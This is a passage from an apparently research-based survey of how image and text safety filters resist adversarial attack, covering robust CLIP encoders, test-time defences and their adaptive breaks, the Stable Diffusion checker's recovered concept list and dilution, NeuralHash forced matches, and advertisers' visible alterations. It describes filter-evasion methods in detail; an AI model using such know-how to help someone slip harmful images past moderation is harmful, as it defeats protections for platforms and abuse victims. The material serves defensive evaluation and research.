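| CLIP with TeCoA | 79.0 | 70.4 | 8.2 | 46.6 |
| DINO with FARE | 84.4 | 67.1 | 26.9 | 54.6 |
| DreamSim | 95.6 | 5.4 | 84.0 | 0.8 |
| LipSim, most robust version | 65.8 | 26.2 | 50.2 | 35.0 |

With FARE, the filter still recognised three quarters of the pornographic images under an attack that had defeated it almost completely with ordinary CLIP. An operator who also blocked the suggestive class would have stopped 81.4% of them. FARE barely reduced the filter's recognition of unaltered neutral images (88.6%, against 89.4% with ordinary CLIP), but the filter labelled more of them as pornographic (7.2% against 4.0%).

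TeCoA reduced accuracy on unaltered images more, as its training loss would suggest. With a different TeCoA encoder, a ViT-B/16, the filter recognised only 32.2% of unaltered pornographic images and labelled 44.8% as neutral. LipSim missed a third of the images even without an attack.

Protection against false alarms is weaker. With the FARE encoder, an attacker could still make the filter misclassify about half of the neutral images, and the filter labelled 34.2% of all attacked neutral images pornographic. Someone who wants a rival's pictures taken down would have a fair chance of succeeding with each one.

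In a second experiment, the researchers compared ImageNet pictures of rifles, assault rifles and revolvers with 500 gun photographs and 500 photographs of animals and everyday objects from Flickr. Under attack at 8/255, recognition fell from 99.1% to 9.9% with ordinary CLIP and from 98.0% to 92.4% with FARE. The FARE result is probably too favourable, because the test pictures came from the ImageNet training set and the FARE encoder had been trained to resist attacks on ImageNet.

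Some filters look for copies of particular banned pictures rather than for a kind of content. An attacker can evade them by pushing a picture's embedding away from its original position, without having to imitate anything. Croce and colleagues tested this with a search engine for photographs of Paris landmarks. They scored it by mean average precision, which is 100 when all the right photographs come first. On unaltered pictures, the FARE encoder scored 64.1, about ten points below ordinary CLIP's 74.6. An attack capped at 4/255 reduced CLIP's score to 2.4 but FARE's only to 58.6.

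### How far the 75% can be trusted

The 75.0% result is for an attacker with partial knowledge. An attacker who also had the reference images could find out which neutral picture was easiest to reach from each pornographic one and target it. Croce and colleagues do not report such an attack on the robust filter, so its robustness to a fully informed attacker is unknown. It cannot be higher than 75.0%, because that attacker could also run the weaker attack.

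Several checks suggest that the FARE encoder doesn't work by hiding its gradients. On the test of human similarity judgements, its accuracy stayed at 74.3% whether the attack ran for 50 steps or 1,000, and fell to zero when the researchers allowed large enough changes. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, made 5,000 queries per image and found nothing that APGD had missed.

The objective of the attack on the filter does not measure whether the attack succeeds. The filter uses only the nearest reference image, but the attack pulls the embedding towards 16 neutral pictures on average. With TeCoA, for both the ConvNeXt-B and the ViT-B/16, the attack was less successful than no attack at all. The share of pornographic images that the ConvNeXt-B filter mislabelled as neutral, which the attack was meant to increase, fell from 9.8% to 8.2%. With the ViT-B/16, the share of pornographic images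 that the filter recognised rose from 32.2% to 36.8%.

Even without the reference images, an attacker could try a stronger attack by aiming at each of the 16 neutral pictures separately, testing the results on a stand-in filter built from public images, and keeping the version that passes by the widest margin. The published results don't show how far below 75.0% this would bring the filter. The drop might be modest, because the encoder does resist being moved, but 75.0% is an upper limit even against an attacker with partial knowledge.

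The figure also applies only to changes within a pixel cap. Jia and colleagues found that adversarially trained encoders respond to misleading words in pictures at least as readily as ordinary CLIP does. The training losses of TeCoA and FARE also don't address borders, crops or painted versions of a scene.

### LAION's detector and the "either detector" rule

Croce and colleagues report attacks on one filter, LAION's detector, with both partial and full knowledge. The detector is a small four-layer network on top of CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder. After links to child sexual abuse material were discovered in LAION-5B, LAION used the detector and a list of digital fingerprints of known illegal images to revise the dataset. Someone who wanted explicit pictures in future versions of the dataset would have a reason to fool the detector.

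The share of unsafe images that the detector catches falls from 99.6% to 28.2% when the attacker has the encoder but not the small network and uses the same 16-picture method at 8/255. When the attacker has both parts, the detector catches no unsafe images and flags every attacked safe image. Keeping the small network secret therefore raised the detection rate under attack by 28 percentage points, but LAION has published that network.

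The researchers then combined LAION's detector with their robust filter and rejected an image if either one flagged it as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, with partial knowledge and without the suggestive class.

| Filter | Safe, unaltered | Unsafe, unaltered | Safe, attacked | Unsafe, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector | 98.2 | 99.6 | 13.1 | 28.2 |
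| Nearest neighbour, ordinary CLIP | 95.4 | 99.4 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
| Nearest neighbour, CLIP with FARE | 92.2 | 98.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 |
| Either LAION's detector or CLIP with FARE | 89.6 | 99.8 | 9.3 | 91.0 |

The combination catches 91.0% of unsafe images under attack, more than either part alone. The researchers attacked each detector separately and counted an image as caught if at least one attack failed. They call this figure a lower bound because a real attacker has to fool both detectors with a single change, which is harder.

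That reasoning holds only if each separate attack is as strong as possible, and these were not. An attacker who has LAION's small network can fool that detector every time. The same calculation would then give the combination only the robust filter's 82.8%, or less if a better attack on that filter exists. The true figure could be higher because an attacker must fool both at once, but only a joint attack would show this.

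The rule has the opposite effect on safe images, because an attacker who wants a false alarm can choose the weaker detector. Only 9.3% of attacked safe images pass. Even without an attack, the combination wrongly rejects 10.4% of safe images, compared with 1.8% for LAION's detector alone. If those rates carried over to a collection of nearly six billion images, the combination would reject about 500 million more harmless pictures. Croce and colleagues consider the loss acceptable for a training set, where a missing picture hurts nobody, but a platform that removes its users' photographs would have more trouble justifying it.

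### Robust text encoders

An image filter that compares pictures with typed phrases uses its text encoder only on the operator's own words, so an attacker never gets to touch it. A filter that checks prompts or messages is more exposed. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, adapted FARE to text to protect such encoders. Their method, LEAF, trains a text encoder g to give a slightly altered sentence S′ the embedding that the original encoder gave the sentence S:

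minimise the average of [ max over S′ with d(S, S′) ≤ k of ‖g_orig(S) − g(S′)‖² ]

The distance d is the number of characters that someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. The researchers set k to 1 for training.

Text has no gradient that points to the best letter to change, so the attack tries candidates. It puts a space at 50 random positions, one at a time, and keeps the position where this moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. Attacking a batch of 128 sentences this way takes about 3 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for the thorough attack the researchers use for evaluation. In a trial run, encoders trained with the two attacks were almost equally robust, at 59.8% and 60.2%.

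The attack is not allowed to introduce a new English word into a sentence. Changing one letter turns "gun" into "gum", and an encoder trained to give the original and altered sentences the same embedding would lose a distinction it needs. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues dropped this rule, the text encoder became more robust, but CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet pictures fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

On a set of news items sorted by topic, LEAF raised accuracy under the worst one-character change from 44.5% to 63.3%. The researchers measured this with the thorough attack rather than the quick one used in training, which makes the result more credible. Training with random character changes alone gave about half of this gain. The encoder was also the most robust of those tested when the attacker could change up to five characters.

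For a text filter, this protects against misspellings. The news test provides no direct evidence about harmful requests. Rewriting a whole sentence goes far beyond the limit, as do the universal suffixes that Liang and colleagues found, which add whole words.

### Counterattacks at test time

Test-time defences appeal to operators because they need no training and leave the encoder as accurate as before, or nearly so. Xing and colleagues based theirs, called TTC (test-time counterattacks), on an oddity of attacked images. When they added a little random noise to an image that PGD had altered, its embedding moved less than that of an ordinary image. They call this "false stability" and picture the attacked image as trapped in a bad region of the embedding space. TTC tries to push it out:

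1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the incoming image, and measure how far the embedding moves relative to its length.
2. If it moves by at least 20%, treat the image as ordinary and stop there.
3. Otherwise, run PGD on the image to move its embedding as far as possible from where it was, using two steps for weak attacks and five for strong ones.
4. Average the changes from all the steps, with more weight on the later ones, and classify the result.

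The counterattack has no information about where the right embedding lies, so it relies on the assumption that almost any move out of the bad region is an improvement.

In tests on 16 datasets, the defence raised average accuracy under attack at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 61.5% to 59.8%. At 4/255, a five-step version raised average accuracy under attack from 0.1% to 20.6%, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images from 59.7% to 34.0%. The number of steps should match the strength of the attack, which an operator doesn't know in advance.

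One collection of tissue samples with only two classes also inflates the 20.6% average. CLIP's accuracy on this collection is no better than chance even without an attack, and TTC scored 47.4% on it. Without that collection, the average is 18.8%.

These figures are all for an attacker who has the encoder but doesn't know about TTC. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks have broken earlier test-time defences, and they give a formula for an adaptive attack on TTC. The attacker approximates the counterattack by a single step, includes it in the objective, and uses PGD to search for an image that is still misclassified after TTC. They report no results for this attack.

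Jiang, Dong and colleagues improved the search in *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025). They argue that the counterattack explores too little of the space because it always follows the gradient. At every step, their version, DOC, adds a random component at right angles to the gradient and carries over part of the previous step's direction. It also replaces the single noise test with an average over several noisy copies, and uses the result to adjust the strength of the counterattack instead of switching it on or off.

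DOC's accuracy averaged 31.0% under PGD at 4/255, about ten points more than TTC's in the same test, and 58.3% on unaltered images. Nearly all of the gain under attack came from the new search directions. Under two other standard attacks, DOC's accuracy fell to 28.2% and about 26%. None of the three attacks was designed for DOC, and the paper's main results include no adaptive attack. The explanation of the noise test is also confused. According to the paper, noise moves the embeddings of attacked images more, but Xing and colleagues found that it moves them less, and DOC's own formula applies the strongest counterattack to the images whose embeddings move least.

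### Correcting the embedding

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, leave the image alone and correct its embedding directly. Their idea is that flipping or rotating an attacked image partly destroys the attack's carefully tuned pattern, so the embeddings of the edited copies should lie closer to the truth. ATAC makes five copies: one flipped, and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. If the embedding shifts in nearly the same direction for all five, with an average cosine similarity of more than 0.85 to the mean shift, ATAC assumes an attack and applies the correction

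f* = f(x) + 7 · (f̄ − f(x))

where f̄ is the average embedding of the copies. (The paper prints the difference with the opposite sign, but that would push the embedding away from the copies and contradict the explanation.) For ordinary images the shifts should point in different directions, so their embeddings stay as they are.

Across 13 collections, ATAC scored 80.9% under attack at 4/255, while TTC scored 19.7%. The best competitor, R-TPT, which adjusts the text prompts using 64 edited copies of each image, scored 33.1%. ATAC took 18 seconds to process 1,000 images, compared with 916 seconds for R-TPT and under 4 for CLIP alone.

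But ATAC's accuracy on unaltered images was only 60.2%, compared with 62.6% for undefended CLIP. ATAC was much more accurate on attacked images than on unaltered ones. On a dataset where the task is to identify which of 211 countries a photograph was taken in, it was right for 16.5% of the unaltered photographs and 65.6% of the attacked ones. No defence can restore information that CLIP never had, so the extra accuracy must have come from the attack.

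Su and Balogh noticed this and worked out why. In the standard test, PGD is given the correct label and pushes the embedding away from it, so the direction of the push reveals the label. ATAC estimates that direction from the edited copies and moves the embedding the opposite way. The factor of 7 carries the embedding far past the copies, towards the correct label.

They confirmed the explanation by changing the attack, using six collections on which ATAC scored 81.4% in the standard test. When they raised the cap to 127.5/255, the score rose to 88.7%. When PGD stopped as soon as the label changed, leaving less for ATAC to detect, the score fell to 54.1%. It fell to 37.5% against an attack that moved the embedding without using the label, and to 35.4% against one that aimed for a particular wrong label.

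Two of these results fail the usual checks on an evaluation. Accuracy should collapse at a cap of 127.5/255, half the pixel range, and stopping an attack early should not make it more effective. Both results show that the standard attack was the wrong one for this defence, so the 80.9% is due more to a flaw in the attack than to the strength of ATAC.

Someone trying to evade a harm filter is like an attacker aiming for a particular label, because the embedding has to end up near something harmless. The 35.4% figure is therefore a better guide than the 80.9% figure, though it still applies only to attackers who don't know about ATAC.

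### What remained after adaptive attacks

Su and Balogh also designed two attacks with full knowledge of ATAC. The first, Avoid, is meant to keep the shifts of the edited copies inconsistent so that the correction never starts. The second, Lure, makes the shifts consistent so that the correction does happen, with pixel changes chosen to make the corrected embedding wrong. Su and Balogh ran comparable attacks on TTC. The table gives accuracy in per cent at a cap of 4/255. The claimed figures all come from 10-step PGD that does not account for the defence.

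| Defence | Unaltered images | Claimed under attack | Adaptive attack | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 56.0 | 20.6 (16 collections) | Yes, by Su and Balogh | 1.3, down from 16.5 (six collections) |
| DOC | 58.3 | 31.0 (16 collections) | None in the main results | Unknown |
| R-TPT, as tested by Su and Balogh | 60.4 | 33.1 (13 collections) | None in that comparison | Unknown |
| ATAC | 60.2 | 80.9 (13 collections) | Yes, by its designers | 7.2, down from 76.7 (six collections) |

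Lure was the stronger attack on both defences. Avoid left ATAC with 24.3%, probably because an attack that pushes hard against the correct label inevitably makes the shifts consistent. A real attacker would try both attacks on each image, so even 7.2% may be slightly too high.

ATAC lost nine tenths of its claimed robustness to the first serious attack on it, and TTC lost even more. Su and Balogh describe the remaining robustness as "nontrivial", which understates the loss. They also point out that attacking ATAC takes longer than attacking TTC, but the difference (0.65 seconds per image versus 0.15) would not deter anyone.

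There is little reason to expect DOC to do better, since it works on the same principle as TTC. Its wider random search doesn't stop an attacker from including the counterattack in the objective and averaging over many runs, as Athalye and colleagues did with earlier randomised defences. Until someone tries this attack on DOC, the 31.0% measures protection only against attackers who don't know DOC is there. An operator might keep that secret for a time, but TTC and DOC come with public code, ATAC's five edits are easy to guess, and an attacker who suspects a test-time defence can prepare for several at once.

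Adversarial training does better under the same standard. The ViT-B/32 encoders trained this way on ImageNet still labelled more than 20% of images correctly against an attacker who had the entire encoder, so their robustness didn't depend on secrecy. The datasets differ from those used to test ATAC, so the defences can't be ranked precisely.

The two approaches can also be combined. When Xing and colleagues added TTC to their FARE encoder, accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 20.0% to 33.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about one point. With TeCoA the gain was only 2.5 points, which they attribute to the encoder's reduced sensitivity. The attacker in this test again knew the encoder but not the counterattack, so only the 20.0% accuracy is known to hold once TTC is public.

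## Case reports of two released filters

Secrets about how a defence works tend to come out once people can copy the software. The image generator Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker, and its developers hid the list of concepts it checked for. Apple built NeuralHash, a detector for known images of child sexual abuse, into its operating systems before switching on the matching. Outsiders had copies of both and reverse-engineered them within weeks.

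### How the Stable Diffusion checker decides

Stability AI announced Stable Diffusion on 10 August 2022 with a limited release for researchers, and released it to everyone 12 days later. The developers added the safety checker to the code three days before the public release, without documentation. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the code how the checker operates.

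The checker runs OpenAI's ViT-L/14 image encoder on each finished picture and compares the embedding with 17 stored concept embeddings, each with its own threshold between 0.18 and 0.22. If the picture's similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the user gets a black image instead.

Three additional concepts, all of which describe children, make the filter stricter. When a picture is close enough to one of them, the checker lowers the other 17 thresholds by 0.01. (The paper's pseudocode lowers them for pictures that don't match, which contradicts its own explanation.)

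### Recovering the hidden concepts

The code contained the concept embeddings but not the phrases behind them. Rando and colleagues recovered the phrases with a dictionary search, a method long used to crack passwords. They collected the 10,000 most common English words, several lists of offensive words and body parts, and the names of popular Reddit forums. They ran CLIP's text encoder on every entry and compared the results with the stored embeddings. A cosine similarity of 1 meant they had found the concept.

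CLIP gives related words similar embeddings, so near misses can guide the search. With a cryptographic hash, a nearly right guess looks no better than a completely wrong one. When a concept had more than one word, the researchers guessed the phrase from the ten closest single words.

The computation took about a minute on a graphics processor that rents for less than a dollar. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly, and their best guesses for the other two had similarities of 0.93 and 0.95. After they published, someone pointed them to a plain list of the concepts in a LAION code repository that nothing linked to. The list confirmed their results and supplied the two missing phrases.

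All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, so the checker lets violence and gore through. The researchers had already noticed this when they generated such pictures without difficulty. The stricter mode doesn't help, even when a violent picture shows a child, because it only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts. Qu and colleagues later defeated the checker with tiny pixel changes, but violent pictures pass without them.

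### Dilution

The checker can also miss sexual content, which it was meant to catch. Harmless detail in a picture can move its embedding away from a stored concept, because the encoder produces one embedding for the whole picture. Rando and colleagues call this dilution.

Suppose an explicit scene alone has a similarity of 0.25 to a stored concept with a threshold of 0.19. The picture also contains harmless surroundings, whose embedding is at right angles to both the scene's embedding and the concept. If the scene and the surroundings contribute equally to the picture's embedding, the similarity drops to 0.25/√2, or about 0.18, and the picture passes. The numbers are invented and a real encoder doesn't simply add up the parts of a picture, but the example shows that a small drop in similarity is enough when scores are so close to the threshold.

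An attacker can use dilution without the concept list or a gradient. In one of the researchers' examples, explicit pictures passed the checker about half the time. The researchers gave individual examples and did not measure a success rate over a large collection, so the 50% is not an estimate of the checker's miss rate.

They suggest dividing a picture into its components and checking each one, which is close to what GuardAlign later did with patches. They also suggest training CLIP to give explicit content more weight, and checking the user's prompt as well as the picture.

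### False alarms and the argument about secrecy

The checker also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for pictures of a well-known politician in swimwear, and the checker blocked 8 of 15, none of which was explicit. When they replaced his name with that of another politician, an actress, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. CLIP places pictures of the first politician close to a general concept for unsuitable content, perhaps because of what people have written about him online. With only 15 pictures, the true rate could be from about 27% to 79%, but the difference from the other prompts is unlikely to be due to chance. The checker also flagged some abstract images that a user had posted.

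When the researchers reported their findings, the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and said they had hidden the list to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues accept this as a valid concern but think the disadvantages are greater. People who built applications on Stable Diffusion could not tell that the checker ignored violence, so they had no reason to add a filter for it. A hidden list can also conceal censorship, because outsiders cannot see which subjects the operator blocks.

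The paper recommends that developers document their filters, keep a public list of known failures and name a contact for people who find new ones. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, and the case supports it fairly well, because the hidden list kept honest developers uninformed for longer than it would have delayed an evader, who could find by trial and error that violent pictures pass.

### Switching the checker off

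The checker runs as a separate step after the generator finishes, and the first release for researchers worked without it. Anyone who runs the open model on their own computer can therefore remove the checker, even if its encoder or concept list is improved. A company that hosts the model on its own servers can keep the checker running and limit how often a user can try.

Rando and colleagues expected that removing harmful images from the training data would prevent misuse better than any filter on the output. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI used LAION's detector to remove adult content from the training images. The company said this also removed many pictures of people, which made people harder to generate, so it filtered less aggressively for version 2.1 the following month. Users can't switch off filtering that was applied to the training data, but they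 can train an open model further on other pictures.

### How NeuralHash turns an embedding into a code

NeuralHash looks for copies of particular images. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (August 2021) announced it as a way to find known abuse images in iCloud Photos, the company's online photo storage, without scanning everyone's pictures on a server. The phone or computer would check each picture before uploading it.

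Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe three steps:

1. The device resizes the image to 360 by 360 pixels.
2. A small neural network with 1.8 million parameters turns it into an embedding f(x) of 128 numbers.
3. The device compares the embedding with 96 fixed directions b₁ to b₉₆ and writes down one bit for each: 1 if bᵢ · f(x) is positive, and 0 if it isn't.

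The result is a 96-bit code called a perceptual hash. Each direction defines a flat boundary through the origin of the embedding space, and its bit records which side the embedding is on. If the directions are random, the chance that a boundary separates two embeddings is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. Two images with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, so roughly 10 of their 96 bits will differ.

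The code is therefore a coarse measure of cosine similarity, and requiring an exact match sets a very strict threshold. Even at a similarity of 0.999, the chance that all 96 bits agree is only about 25%. The strict threshold makes accidental matches rare, but it also means an evader may need to flip only one bit.

### Apple's planned safeguards

A match could have led to a police investigation, so Apple added several safeguards. The device would compare each code with an encrypted database of codes from child protection organisations, using a protocol that hides the result from the device. It would then upload the photograph with an encrypted "safety voucher" that contained the result and a low-resolution copy. Apple's servers could open the matching vouchers only after an account passed a threshold number of matches, which Apple (2021) expected to set at 30.

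A second perceptual hash on the server would then check the low-resolution copies, to reject harmless images that someone had altered to match. Finally, Apple's staff would look at the copies, and if they confirmed the finding, they would close the account and report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports.

In Apple's own test, 3 of 100 million ordinary photographs and none of about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults matched the database by mistake. Apple aimed to wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion, and chose the threshold using a more cautious assumption of one false match per million photographs. At that rate, the chance of 30 or more false matches in a library of a million photographs would be about 10⁻³³.

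The calculation assumes that false matches happen by accident and independently of each other. That assumption is false if someone deliberately sends a person 30 altered images. It may not fully hold for ordinary libraries either, because they contain many nearly identical photographs, and if one matches by mistake, the others may too.

### Forced matches and evasions

Apple had said that security researchers would be able to inspect the code on its devices, so it could not easily keep the network secret. A programmer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a way to extract it. Anish Athalye, who had earlier helped to break the defences that relied on obfuscated gradients, released a program that gives two images the same code. Struppek and colleagues then extracted a copy of the network from a Mac and tested it systematically. On 100,000 images, the codes from their rebuilt version and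 a separately extracted copy differed in a single bit.

The researchers did not have the database of abuse images, so they used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs instead. For each of 10,000 other photographs, they picked the closest dog code and adjusted the pixels until all 96 bits matched. To evade detection, they altered photographs until at least one bit of the code changed. They repeated this with changes only along the edges of objects, and again with changes to as few pixels as possible. The table gives the results, with structural similarity to the original in the third column (1 means identical).

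| Objective | Succeeded | Structural similarity | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the code of a dog photograph | 90.81% | 0.965 | 1,190 |
| Change the code, altering any pixels | 100% | 0.9999 | 5 |
| Change the code, altering only edges | 99.95% | 0.9996 | 150 |
| Change the code, altering as few pixels as possible | 98.21% | 0.9989 | 3,095 |

The forced matches sometimes left visible patches of colour, but changing the code required only tiny edits. In the unrestricted attack, the largest change to any pixel value averaged about half a step on the scale from 0 to 255. Two limitations of this attack don't help the defence much. Saving the image in an ordinary format rounds each value to a whole step, which might partly undo such a small change, and one flipped bit would not be enough if the system also accepted near matches. However, a longer version of the attack flipped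 more than half of the bits in every image's code and still left an average structural similarity of 0.96.

Struppek and colleagues also applied ordinary edits, which require no knowledge of the network, to 1.28 million photographs. Compression and changes to colour saturation altered only about 1% to 2% of the code's bits. Some geometric edits, including one that the recipient can undo without losing any information, altered about 30%. Apple had described NeuralHash as stable under slight cropping and resizing, but the researchers found that both changed the code, and that stronger edits changed it more.

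### Whether the safeguards would have worked

The 90.81% figure applies only to the first stage of Apple's system. To get an innocent person reported, an attacker would have to know codes that are in the database. Struppek and colleagues point out that a government might have access to them and a criminal could compute some from abuse images they already had. The attacker would then have to plant enough altered images to pass the threshold and fool the second hash without having seen it, and a human reviewer would still see harmless pictures.

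Apple never released the second hash, so no outsider could test how often images forced to match the first hash would also match the second. Together the safeguards look reasonably strong against false accusations, if the reviewers are careful and nobody pressures them. Struppek and colleagues recommend a second hash on the server, but note that the provider must then be able to read the images there.

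None of these steps makes evasion harder. The threshold makes it slightly easier, because an account with too few matches to reach it faces no consequences. An evader could also avoid detection without any mathematics by turning off iCloud Photos, since Apple's review confirms that devices compute no codes when it is off. The security blog Educated Guesswork concluded at the time that the design assumed no one would seriously try to evade it. On that view, the attacks on the code changed little, because the system could only have caught people who left iCloud Photos on.

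### Withdrawal and the position in 2026

Apple paused the plan, then dropped it in December 2022. In a letter to a child safety group, Apple (2023) explained that scanning privately stored photographs would give data thieves new targets and could lead to mass surveillance, since governments might request searches for political or religious content. It also mentioned parents on other platforms who had come under suspicion over innocent pictures of their babies. The letter does not give evasion as a reason, so the case is poor evidence that technical attacks defeated the project.

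Apple kept a different kind of detector on its devices. It warns children before they view or send nude images, and adults can switch on similar warnings for themselves. The device does all the processing, and Apple gets no access to the images. A false alarm gives the user an unnecessary warning, and most adults who want the warnings have no reason to evade them.

NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) took a copy from an iPhone and computed the codes of 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces to measure how often different pictures share a code without any manipulation. If the codes were random, the first match would be expected after about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images. It came after about 70,000, and the full set contained 12 matches. A set of the same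 size without people contained none.

The 12 coincidences are still rare, since they came from about 20 billion possible pairs. Portraits with similar framing are also a severe test. But the coincidences show that a false match rate measured on mixed photographs may understate the rate for faces. NeuralHash also gave different codes to about two thirds of the pairs that the researchers considered identical or nearly identical. Some of these were separate photographs with very similar poses, and the test counted only exact matches, so Apple's full system would probably have missed a smaller share of copies. Apple reproduced all the results and told the researchers it was looking for solutions. A newer version, on Macs since early 2024, performed much the same.

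European law currently permits providers to scan messages but does not require anyone to match images on users' devices. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), interim rules allow providers to scan content that is not end-to-end encrypted until 3 April 2028. Negotiators on permanent rules have provisionally excluded end-to-end encrypted content, which is the main reason to match images on the device, and plan to meet again on 8 December 2026. In July 2026, a US judge dismissed a lawsuit against Apple over abuse images on iCloud and said that it was up to lawmakers to act, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026). West Virginia's similar suit continues in state court, according to Douglas's *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court* (2026).

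### Secrecy, coverage and control of the device

Apple's hidden list was much harder to uncover than Stable Diffusion's. Stable Diffusion's list consisted of short English phrases, which anyone with the public encoder could guess. Apple's contained codes for illegal photographs, which can't be guessed using a dictionary of English words, and encryption on the device protected it further. Secrecy was also more useful for Apple's list, because an attacker needs the list to force a false match, though not to evade detection.

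Both detectors also missed some harmful images for reasons that greater robustness would not fix. The Stable Diffusion checker had no concept for violence, though its developers could have added phrases and thresholds for it. NeuralHash was meant to recognise only images already in the database, so a newly made abuse image would pass however stable the codes were. Detecting new material would require a detector that classifies images by their content, which would have the same overlapping scores and false alarms as the filters for sexual images. European negotiators are still arguing about whether voluntary scanning should cover new material.

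An attacker could plausibly use false alarms as a weapon only where they hurt someone other than the person who made the image. When the Stable Diffusion checker wrongly flags an image on a home computer, the user gets a black picture and can try again or remove the checker. A false match in Apple's system could have caused an innocent person to lose their account and be reported to the authorities, which explains why Apple planned so many checks after the initial match.

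Running a detector on the user's device gives an evader a copy to study and often a way to avoid running it. Stable Diffusion's users control the whole program, so they can remove the filter. Apple controls its operating system much more tightly, but it had tied the matching to an optional service, so users could avoid the scan by not using that service. Making the scan compulsory would remove that option but increase the danger that Apple later cited. Abelson and colleagues (2024) argue that scanning on users' devices would neither reliably prevent crime nor prevent surveillance. The NeuralHash experiments support their argument about evasion, but their argument about surveillance depends on what governments would do.

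Neither case involved real users evading a detector. Apple never switched the matching on, and Rando and colleagues were looking for failures rather than counting how often users caused them. Researchers could study these two detectors because they had access to the software. Companies that keep their filters on their own servers seldom let outsiders examine them, so these two cases are weak evidence of how often other detectors fail.

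## Observations of people who evade filters

Only observation can show which of the attacks demonstrated in laboratories evaders actually use, and whether they use others. Observations are scarce, partly because a successful evasion looks like any other accepted upload. The best collection comes from 2018, when advertisers were posting altered pornography on Chinese social media.

### Altered sexual advertisements

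In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues gathered 4,042,698 images from two platforms that ban explicit content. From March to July 2018, their program repeatedly checked the newest posts in the 63 most active forums of Baidu Tieba to collect images before moderators deleted them. In July and August, it collected images from comments on Sina Weibo, a microblogging service.

The search program looked for sexual pictures that carried contact details and had been altered to get past a detector. Advertisers who use such pictures have to leave an address, account name or QR code readable, and enough of the sexual content clear to attract customers. The program therefore kept images with text or codes, located the people in them and ran a classifier on each person separately. It submitted the images it found to four widely used detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and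 counted an image only if at least one of them missed it.

The search found 4,353 images, about one in 900. All the alterations were easy to see.

| Type of alteration | Share of images |
|---|---|
| Noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Colour change | 3.7% |
| Added texture | 3.0% |
| Transparency and overlays | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers often combined alterations, with at least three types in 816 of the images.

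Each detector caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the images, and 35.6% got past all four. These figures understate how well the detectors handle altered advertisements in general, because the researchers left out any image that all four caught. If the detectors had failed independently, only about 19% of the images would have passed all four. An alteration that fools one detector apparently tends to fool the others too, so evaders can sometimes get past several detectors with the same alteration, without computing anything.

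Most of the images advertised pornographic videos, websites and apps, including apps for live shows and paid sex. Others advertised gambling, drugs or goods for video games, and some advertised child abuse material. The three largest campaigns accounted for 56% of the images. In the largest, 1,314 accounts posted 1,325 images over three months to promote at least seven sex apps, and 1,238 of those images were versions of the same picture. Some advertisers seem to have taken a rival's altered picture, erased the contact details and added their own.

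### How much the advertisers knew

Yuan and colleagues also looked for images with barely visible changes that got past all four detectors, as a gradient attack might produce. They found none. To test their search program, they made 200 images with a standard gradient attack on Yahoo's model, and the program detected 196. They concluded that the advertisers probably relied on a fixed set of alterations.

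This is good evidence that the advertisers didn't try to hide what they changed, but weaker evidence about how they chose the changes. Someone who tests 20 versions of a picture on a detector and posts the one that passes leaves the same visible noise as someone who guesses.

Judging by their QR codes, some advertisers seem to have known what kind of detection they faced. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 codes, but those codes still worked in WeChat, the app the advertisers' customers used. Advertisers also replaced telltale words with slang or similar-sounding characters, apparently to avoid text detection. For an operator's purposes, these are adaptive attacks, although making them did not require gradients.

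The study covers two platforms in a country with unusually strict rules. A smaller check of Twitter found only six such images among 80,000. The detectors also predate CLIP, so their catch rates are weak evidence of how well current similarity filters work. The evaders' methods remain more relevant, since Alecci and colleagues found in 2026 that simple visible edits still got some images past commercial services.

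### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that what Yuan and colleagues saw is typical. In their view, real attackers use simple tactics, so companies give little priority to the attacks that fill the research literature. The idea grew out of a July 2022 seminar where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

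They offer several kinds of evidence:

- They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients.
- A security company gave them data from its phishing detector, a neural network that looks for fraudulent websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were simply unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined 100 evasive pages more closely and found tricks that had been known for decades.
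- In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was also the first to submit its solution and the winner was the last, so counting queries misses much of what an attack costs in human time.
- Facebook's spam filter has several layers, each of which combines machine learning with other techniques, and the first layers are meant to stop attacks that need many attempts. Its response is also delayed, which makes it harder for a spammer to learn what triggered it.

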